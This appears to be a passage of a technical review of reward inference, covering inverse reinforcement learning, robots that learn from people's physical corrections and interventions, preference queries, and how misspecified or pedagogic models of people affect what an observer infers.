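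They tested it on 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. When both agents modelled each other, they almost never cooperated at λ = 0, but both cooperated in 95% of rounds at λ = 0.6. Near the threshold, at λ = 0.4, learning about a caring partner raised mutual cooperation only from 47% to 53%. Modelling the other agent accurately therefore did little to make an observer considerate.

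Caring about the partner's reward also had a disadvantage. Against a partner that defects, cooperating gives the observer 0 and the partner 5, for a weighted score of 5λ, while defecting scores 1. An observer with λ above 0.2 therefore gets a higher weighted score by cooperating. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it cooperated throughout and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner, even though it could predict that the partner would defect.

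### Telling kindness from taste

If actors can care about each other, there is a further way to misread them. A cook who passes an onion to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may want the colleague to succeed. An observer that looks for an analogy with its own goals would probably infer the first. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two explanations by modelling the reward that agent i pursues in a group of n as

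Rᵢ = rᵢ + ( λᵢ / (n − 1) ) Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own (intrinsic) reward, the sum runs over the other members of the group, and λᵢ is the agent's altruism. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 gives their average reward the same weight as its own, and one with a negative λ wants them to do badly.

An observer who watches only one group usually can't tell the two explanations apart, but seeing the same agent with different partners can separate them. If the cook's next colleague has no use for onions, a kind cook will stop passing them, while one who enjoys passing them will carry on. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if the observer sees every agent in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, the observer can identify each agent's altruism exactly and that agent's own reward up to a constant. One more agent than the game requires is enough to form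 these groups. The proof assumes that the agents act like Boltzmann actors who respond to one another.

In random three-player games with four agents to choose from, the error in the estimated altruism was 0.024 when the observer saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw the same amount of behaviour from only one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom work at a time. The observer inferred the chefs' own rewards, which the designers used to build an AI partner with a chosen level of altruism. When the observer had seen all three pairs, the partners affected the chefs' welfare almost exactly as partners built from the true rewards would have. When the designers instead used an existing IRL method that had seen only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism left the chef working with it no better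 off and sometimes worse off, because the AI was working towards rewards that the chef didn't have.

The method needs a large record of behaviour, which in the kitchen was 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. It also assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and are equally kind to everyone. A robot that only sees one couple in their own kitchen would have no second group to compare them with.

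## A robot arm that learns from a person's push

If a robot arm carries a cup too high above a table, someone nearby can push the arm down. Most robot arms give way like a spring and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the reward function the person wants the robot to follow. The robot is the observer and the person is the actor. The robot revises its estimate during the push and replans the rest of its path, so the person can see almost at once what it has inferred and push again if the estimate is wrong.

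### From a force to new weights

The reward for a path is θ · Φ(path), where Φ adds up features such as the cup's height along the path, and θ contains their weights. Only the person knows θ. In principle, the robot could track the probability of every possible θ and account for all of them when it plans. In a longer account of the work, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note that recent planners couldn't find an exact solution to even a toy problem of this kind within a second. That problem had four state variables, and a seven-joint arm has 14. The robot therefore keeps only its best guess at θ and plans a single path.

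To interpret a push, the robot first estimates the path that the person had in mind:

corrected path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

U is the person's force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the effect smoothly over neighbouring points while keeping both ends of the path fixed, and μ sets how far the path bends.

The robot then assumes that people prefer corrections that increase the reward and take little effort:

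P(corrected | planned, θ) ∝ exp( θ · Φ(corrected) − λ ‖corrected − planned‖² )

This resembles the path model in maximum-entropy IRL, with an added penalty for effort. Calculating the exact probability would require a sum over all possible paths. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it around the planned path, which leaves only one term that depends on θ, namely θ · Δ, where Δ = Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned). This term grows without limit as θ moves in the direction of Δ, so they add a normal prior with variance α, centred on the initial weights θ₀. After one push, the best estimate maximises

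θ · Δ − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

Setting the slope to zero gives Δ = (θ − θ₀) / α. Each further push adds another term of the same kind, so the update is

θ ← θ + α ( Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned) )

The observer in the earlier walking example made the same kind of update, but it assumed the walker had picked the best route. Here, the corrected path only has to be better than the planned one, so the person doesn't need to demonstrate the whole task.

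The robot stores only its weights, and each update requires two sets of feature totals and one new path. The updates don't shrink as the estimate improves, unlike those in Li and Burdick's method, so the robot stops learning only when the person stops pushing.

The approximations increased regret only slightly in a simple simulation with one unknown weight. On a normalised scale, regret was 0.62 for this rule, compared with 0.55 for a robot that kept probabilities for two candidate weights.

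### Less pushing, but no more predictable

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried the rule on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm started out tilting the cup, carrying it too high or passing it over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that only gave way like a spring when pushed.

With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were highly significant. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how well the robot understood the person rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and ratings of how little correction it needed rose from 1.25 to 5.1. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the other robot couldn't learn. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand, so the study didn't test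 how well the robot would learn people's own preferences.

Participants didn't find the learning robot easier to predict than the springy one. They rated the ease of anticipating its responses at 4.7, against 4.9 for the springy robot, which was not a significant difference. One said that after a hard push the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". So people can see what a robot has learned without finding its responses easier to anticipate.

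Frequent updates may still help people check the robot's conclusions. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that when a robot updates only after a batch of corrections, the person may not know which correction caused the change. If the robot updates after each correction, the person can see how it interpreted that correction.

### A push that changes two features

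Pushing a jointed arm in exactly one direction is hard. Suppose the robot's weights are 0 on the cup's height and 0.5 on the cup's distance from a laptop, and the person's are −0.3 and 0.5. The person wants the cup lower but agrees with the robot about the laptop. The planned path scores 0.8 for height and 0.5 for distance. The person pushes the cup down, but the arm also swings towards the laptop, so the corrected path scores 0.5 for height and 0.4 for distance.

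With α = 1, the weights change by −0.3 and −0.1, to −0.3 and 0.4. The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, but also closer to the laptop. The person now has to push the arm away from the laptop. If this second push raises the height score by 0.05 and the distance score by 0.1, the weights become −0.25 and 0.5, which undoes part of the first correction.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues solved this in 2018 by having the robot change only one weight at a time. The robot assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature, so it changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Ideally, it would work out how adjusting each weight alone would change the features of its best path, then choose the weight whose effect best matches the push, but that would take too long during a push. In the example, the weights become −0.3 and 0.5 after a single push, which is what the person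 wanted.

This restricted rule takes almost no extra computation, but it discards information. If the person deliberately pushes the cup down and away from the laptop, changing the scores by −0.3 and +0.2, the robot ignores the second change. If a clumsy push changes them by −0.1 and −0.3, the robot learns only from the second change, which the person didn't intend. But the person can correct another feature a moment later, because the robot chooses which feature to update at every time step.

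In simulations, the two rules performed identically when the person pushed perfectly. When the person's pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the robot needed correction on an average of 5.24 time steps under the full rule and 3.56 under the restricted one.

### Was the restricted rule slower?

Twelve people then compared the rules on a real arm. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but nobody told them to correct one feature at a time. The table shows Losey and colleagues' comparison of the restricted rule with the full rule.

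| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final error in cup angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in height above the table | Larger | Smaller |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
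| Total force | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The restricted rule therefore wasn't measurably slower, although a study of twelve people could easily miss a small difference. Its one clear disadvantage was that the robot learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong. This is probably because whenever a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot adjusted the weight on the angle and learned nothing about the height.

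The restricted rule's smaller number of wrong changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because that rule changes only one weight each time while the full rule changes both. Choosing the one weight at random would also roughly halve the mistakes. The better final weights in the harder task are more convincing.

Participants rated the restricted rule as better at learning what they intended and less likely to make mistakes they had to undo. They didn't rate it as significantly more successful overall, or say its mistakes were easier to undo. According to the 2018 paper's abstract, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people did better with the restricted rule, especially when several features needed changing. But the later account concludes that it isn't yet clear which rule is better for simple tasks.

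Neither rule works if the robot has no feature for what the person wants to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot check whether the person could have produced the same change in the features it knows with less effort. If so, the person probably meant something else, and the robot should learn less from the push. Under both rules, the robot also treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that accounts for how several pushes are related.

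### Learning when nobody intervenes

A person who watches a robot and leaves it alone also provides evidence. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses this evidence in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. An expert watches a car drive itself, takes over when it is about to leave the track, brings it back to safety and returns control.

The learner assumes that its uninterrupted actions were good enough, that the situation just before the expert took over was bad, and that the expert's recovery was close to optimal. It turns these assumptions into constraints on its Q-values, adds them to the constraints from earlier drives, and updates the Q-values to fit them all. Its memory use therefore grows with experience, unlike that of the push update.

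In real and simulated driving, the car learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute in total. This takes much less effort than labelling the right action for every state the car visits, as an older method requires. But the minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching. The method also trains the car only to behave in ways the expert would tolerate, so it can't learn which of two acceptable routes the expert prefers.

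A lack of correction doesn't always mean approval, however. In a study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, a reliable version of the robot would have succeeded 75% of the time and an unreliable one 25%. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

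Wang and colleagues report that people trusted the unreliable robot too much and the reliable one too little, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People failed to correct 11% of the unreliable robot's failures and unnecessarily corrected 2% of its successes. For the reliable robot, the figures were 3% and 10%.

These figures don't fit the rest of the results. They imply that failures made up about 26% of uncorrected attempts for the unreliable robot and 1% for the reliable one, but Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7%. If the labels of the two conditions were switched, the implied figures would be 3.7% for the reliable robot and 8.5% for the unreliable one, close to the reported 4.1% and 7.1%. The labels may therefore be reversed, in which case the original predictions were right. Either way, about 4% to 7% of uncorrected attempts were failures, and a learner that treats a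 lack of correction as approval would learn from these failures as if they were successes.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model the probability that a person will intervene. A person is more likely to intervene when the value of what they would prefer exceeds the value they expect from the robot by more than some threshold. If they don't intervene, that is evidence, but not proof, that the robot is behaving well. They report that a robot can learn a policy from a handful of interventions.

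The time before an intervention also contains information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections of a robot arm from a dataset with 120 participants. They trained one neural network on how people corrected the robot, assuming that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the planned path. They trained a second network on when people intervened, assuming that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until that moment.

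The correction was better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and the decline before it was better for predicting when they would intervene. In preliminary tests, predictions of when a person would intervene were off by 0.94 seconds on average when based on the decline, against 1.12 to 1.18 seconds when based on the correction. Combining the two networks gave good results on both tasks, even for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

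With a neural network, comparing paths point by point also worked much better than comparing whole paths. The mismatch between the inferred and true goals was 0.07 with point-by-point comparison and 0.70 with whole paths. With a weighted sum of features, the figures were 1.57 and 1.70. The push update uses a weighted sum and compares whole paths, so it might gain little from switching to point-by-point comparison. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it isn't known whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

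### Questions that people can answer

A robot can show someone two paths and ask which is better, instead of waiting for a correction. Questions that are efficient in theory may be hard to answer. If a robot knows only that someone's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the range, but few people could tell the difference.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found this problem in a popular method called volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. They proved that showing the person two identical paths is an optimal question by this method's criterion, even though the answer reveals nothing. They proposed choosing the question with the highest information gain:

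gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure the person would be about their own answer, averaged over the possible weights.

Suppose the robot considers both answers equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. If the person can't tell the paths apart, the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the person would choose the better path 88% of the time, the second term is 0.53 bits and the gain is 0.47 bits. If they would always choose the better path, the second term is zero and the gain is 1 bit.

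Choosing questions this way takes about as much computation as volume removal. With simulated people, it also led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning in all four test environments. Designers therefore don't have to give up information to make questions easier, because a question provides less information when people often answer it wrongly.

On average, people rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks tested. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and twelve answered questions about a robot reaching around obstacles. Each saw 15 questions from each method in random order. In the driving and tossing tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions. However, the method estimates difficulty with a Boltzmann model of choice, in which a question is easy whenever the two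 paths differ enough in reward. The model leaves out other sources of difficulty, such as having to weigh many small differences at once.

To address this, Bıyık and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts a cost from the information gain:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Here ε is a base penalty for asking any question, and the differences are absolute values. The robot favours pairs of paths that differ mainly in one feature, for much the same reason that the restricted push rule changes one weight at a time. It stops asking when even the best question's penalty exceeds its value. Unlike the basic method, this one can choose a less informative question because it is easier to interpret. Bıyık and colleagues tested it only with simulated people, so they don't know whether real people find such questions easier, or whether fewer mistakes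 would make up for the lost information.

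## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Every observer above relies on an assumption about how people choose. The limited-planner observer assumes that people plan a little at a time, EMOTE assumes that the actor's goals resemble the observer's, and the robot arm assumes that people intended the changes their push made. A more human-like assumption should give better reward estimates if it is closer to how people actually choose, but it can also lead the observer to infer more from behaviour than the behaviour supports.

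### A detour out of habit

Suppose a person walks home every day. The main road takes 10 minutes and the path through a park takes 12. They started taking the park path when the main road was closed and never switched back. They don't care about the park and would rather get home sooner.

An observer knows that each minute has a reward of −1, but not what walking through the park is worth. It considers w = 0 and w = 4 equally likely at first. If w = 0, the park route is worth −12 and the other route −10, so a Boltzmann actor with α = 1 goes through the park with probability 0.12. If w = 4, the park route is worth −8 and the probability is 0.88. After seeing the person walk through the park once, the observer gives w = 4 a probability of 0.88. After five walks, the odds in favor of w = 4 are about 22,000 to 1, and the observer is almost certain of a preference that the person doesn't have.

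The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats each one as independent, so it can't explain why someone would make the same mistake every day. Suppose a second observer allows a 20% chance that the person goes through the park out of habit, whatever w is. After five walks, it gives w = 4 a probability of 0.76. After twenty, the probability falls to 0.57, because a Boltzmann actor who liked the park would probably have taken the main road two or three times by then. The first observer becomes more certain with the same evidence. The second observer does better only because its designer included habits in its model.

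### Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could learn a person's biases and preferences together, without such help. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

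For every possible reward function R, some planning rule p produces the person's policy π, because p could ignore R and always output π. The walker may love parks and plan well, or may want to get home but be acting out of habit. Unlike ordinary reward ambiguity, this problem doesn't go away when the observer sees the person in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and it still can't tell which reward function is the person's.

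When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs π whatever the reward. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second, so the person gets a reward of -1 for following π and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each pair adds only a few lines to a program that generates π. Since every correct pair also generates π, no correct pair can be much simpler than π.

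Negating both parts of the true pair also gives a pair of similar complexity, which describes someone with exactly the opposite preferences who always acts against them. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists among the simplest explanations of human behaviour that people are always fully rational, that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences.

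The argument also depends on the true pair being more complex than the absurd ones, which is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from preferences. But a pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, where one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Small differences in length matter too, because each extra bit halves a pair's probability under the usual simplicity prior. If negating both parts took ten extra bits, the negated pair would be about a thousand times less probable.

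These objections weaken the argument, but they don't show that simplicity would find the right pair. The shortest description of how a brain produces behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. A wrong division also does more harm here than in physics. A physical theory that predicts every event correctly is useful however it separates laws from initial conditions, but a robot that helps someone has to pursue their preferences without copying their mistakes.

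Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people understand each other because they share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives the example of Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. Alice may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose. A friend could probably guess which, but only by relying on such assumptions. Human inference contains assumptions that an observer can't learn from behaviour alone, which gives designers a reason to copy it that is unrelated to speed.

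### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied an observer that picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability.

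They first show that even if a person differs from the model by only an arbitrarily small amount in every state, the squared error in θ can be more than half the largest possible. They can construct such a person for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations.

In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person is a Boltzmann actor, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, fewer than one choice in a million falls inside it, so the model is almost perfect. But an observer who sees only one choice, and sees it fall in the interval, infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

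Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the construction places the quirk exactly where the observer happens to look. Under a further assumption, they proved that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The first average is over possible sets of demonstrations, and the second is over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how quickly the slope of an action's probability changes with θ. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in θ.

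The assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy the assumption, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates it. They don't address reward ambiguity, because they assume that the data identify a single θ.

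They also derived limits on the KL divergence for particular biases. If the model uses a discount factor γ and a short-sighted person really uses γ′, the average divergence is at most

2 |A| R |γ − γ′| / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ′) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible size of a reward. With four actions, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the limit is 720. The divergence can't exceed about 200 in such a task anyway, so the formula is useful only when the model is already close to correct.

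In experiments with three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer one worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step and lava along the way. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the observer's model of the person, without sudden jumps. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game in which the observer had to infer where the landing pad was.

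Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' combined behaviour and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model from a near-optimal player towards this policy, the reward estimate steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and each change moved the model directly towards the policy treated as true. In practice, correcting one bias may make the estimate worse if another bias had been cancelling it out.

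### Teaching is different from performing well

People who know that a robot is learning from them may change their behaviour to help it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game. The person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward parameters θ. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's reward, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it doesn't try to get coffee for itself. Because the robot's mistakes also reduce the person's reward, the person has a reason to teach it.

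An expert's demonstration may teach a robot poorly, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. In the paper's main example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Teaching this way is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

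Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated two kinds of people showing a robot which parts of a map were valuable. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher visited other good areas too. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better and later behaved better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. Teaching helped even though the robot used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which treated the teacher as an expert.

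### Treating people as teachers

A robot that expects a person to teach it can draw stronger conclusions from the person's actions. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built such a robot from psychological models of how people teach. The simulated person follows a Boltzmann policy whose Q-values depend on the robot's current beliefs, so an action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher value. The robot uses the same model to interpret the person's actions.

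In one example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. A robot using standard IRL doesn't make this inference, because it assumes that people act as if the robot already knew what they wanted.

With four possible recipes and fairly reliable simulated people (a confidence parameter of 5), a teacher paired with a robot that expected teaching made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for an expert paired with a standard IRL robot. With very noisy people (a parameter of 1), the rates were 29% and 24%. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The comparison also changed both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show what happens when a robot expects a teacher and gets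 someone who is just doing the task.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this mismatch. They call a person who simply pursues the reward literal and one who tries to teach it pedagogic. They call a robot literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it expects. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

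Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, and the person uses the pavement. A literal robot lowers the chance to one in three, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If the person is literal and the grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot will be certain of the wrong answer half the time. A literal robot that sees a teacher use the pavement makes a smaller mistake, because it favours the right answer but is less sure than it should be.

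Milli and Dragan proved that the same holds in any task where the person and the robot share a reward:

pedagogic robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with literal person ≥ pedagogic robot with literal person

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because, under the paper's definition, teaching works at least as well as literal behaviour when the robot is literal. The ranking shows which mismatch is worse, but a pedagogic robot could still be the better choice if most people teach.

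They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants, the literal ones, earned points only for their own moves. The others, the teachers, knew that another person would learn from their path, and earned extra points for how well that person did. A literal robot watching the teachers inferred the reward significantly more accurately than a pedagogic robot watching the literal participants, as the proof predicts. When both robots watched the teachers, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate, but not significantly.

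This is partly because people who were asked to teach didn't always do so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after a fall of this size, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

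### Better prediction, worse inference

A model in which teachers switch between literal and pedagogic actions predicted their behaviour much better than either of the original models. But giving the pedagogic robot this model didn't make its reward estimates more accurate.

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that better predicts people's actions may not better infer their rewards. The example has two possible rewards, A and B, and three actions. Action 1 occurs only under A and action 3 only under B, so only action 2 is ambiguous. In nine observations, people with reward A took action 1 twice and action 2 once, while people with reward B took action 2 twice and action 3 four times.

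Both models give the same probabilities for A. For B, one model gives action 2 a probability of 1/3 and action 3 a probability of 2/3, which matches the data exactly. The other reverses these numbers, so it makes the observed actions only a quarter as probable. But the accurate model gives action 2 the same probability under A and B, so the action provides no information about the reward. The less accurate model treats action 2 as evidence for B, which is right two times out of three. The probability it assigns to the whole set of true rewards is 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (The paper's expression for the first figure has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.)

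A human-like model may predict behaviour well and still give worse reward estimates. To find out whether the model improves those estimates, researchers must test it where they know the true reward.

### Biases that reveal more than good choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ran such tests with simulated people. They created biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, a lower discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and distorted transition probabilities make them too optimistic or convinced that they control chance events. The observer used exact Bayesian inference, so any errors came from the person's behaviour or the model of it.

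When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But when the observer knew the bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In 20 random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards, this held at the right strength for every bias tested except one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

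The walk home shows how this can happen. A perfectly rational person would take the main road whether the park was worth 0 or 1, because the detour costs 2, so an observer couldn't tell which from their choices. A Boltzmann actor would go through the park on about 12% of walks if it was worth 0 and 27% if it was worth 1. After enough walks, an observer who knew the noise level could tell which value was right.

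Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows the type of bias, but not its exact strength, does better than one who assumes noise alone. This supports work on more human-like models, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the observer has to learn the type of bias from something other than behaviour.

### Drivers who anticipate each other

A driver who speeds up next to a merging car may care little about safety or may expect the other driver to give way. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) separates these explanations by inferring how many steps ahead each driver reasons about the other. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0, and so on. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the levels and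 updates them with Bayes' rule after each action. It then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded behaviour more probable, taking into account its uncertainty about the levels.

Tian and colleagues learned from 30 real merges and tested the results on 15 others. They compared their method with two alternatives. One assumes every driver reasons one step ahead, and the other assigns drivers the roles of leader and follower in advance.

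| Measure | Inferred levels | One step for everyone | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the real paths | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Correct predictions of who would yield | 93% | 73% | 60% |

The learned rewards also seem plausible. Merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers who had the right of way put more weight on progress and comfort. But nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the test measures only how well each method predicts behavior. Milli and Dragan's example shows why good prediction isn't enough to establish that the inferred rewards are right. The test set was also small. If each merge counts as one decision, the three methods got 14, 11 and 9 right out of 15.

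The levels are easy to update during a merge, but learning the rewards takes much more computation. The method learns them from a complete set of recordings, and each time it adjusts them, it solves a planning problem with 250,000 states for each driver at each level above 0. It also assumes that a driver's level stays constant throughout a merge, although Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to try to out-think each other at the start.

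The candidate models also have to include one close to the truth. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) simulated pairs of rescuers who inferred each other's goals from a list of typical ones. The method recovered rewards similar to the true ones when the list included goals close to the real ones, but it did not converge on an answer when the list included goals opposed to them.

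### Assuming only how far people fall short

An observer can also avoid modelling how people make mistakes and assume only a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this approach to learn from several people with the same true reward, none of whom acts optimally. For each person, the observer keeps every reward function R that satisfies

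(best possible total under R) − (person's total under R) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit for that person. It then keeps only the reward functions that satisfy the condition for everyone.

If the observer assumes that the walker is optimal, it must conclude that the park is worth at least 2. If it allows the walker to fall short of optimal by up to 2, the park may be worth anything from 0 up. Suppose a second person with the same preferences takes the main road, and the observer allows them to fall short by up to 1. The park can then be worth at most 3. The observer hasn't mistaken the habit for a preference, but it can only narrow the park's value to between 0 and 3.

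Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the set approaches the one an optimal demonstrator would give if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are tight. The set can also approach it when every demonstrator is far from optimal, if their different strengths rule out enough wrong rewards.

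One test of the second case used a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. The error was how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error for maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' usual long routes as evidence of what they wanted. In a test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The new method ranked the correct answer above a near miss 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

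The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They can rule out that people want the opposite of what they pursue, because most people would then be acting far from optimally. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies the limits, so Kim and colleagues choose, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy.

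The method also fails if a limit is too strict. If the observer allowed the habitual walker to fall short by only 1, it would conclude that the park was worth at least 1 and exclude the true value of 0. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. That check requires an independent way to recognise good performance.
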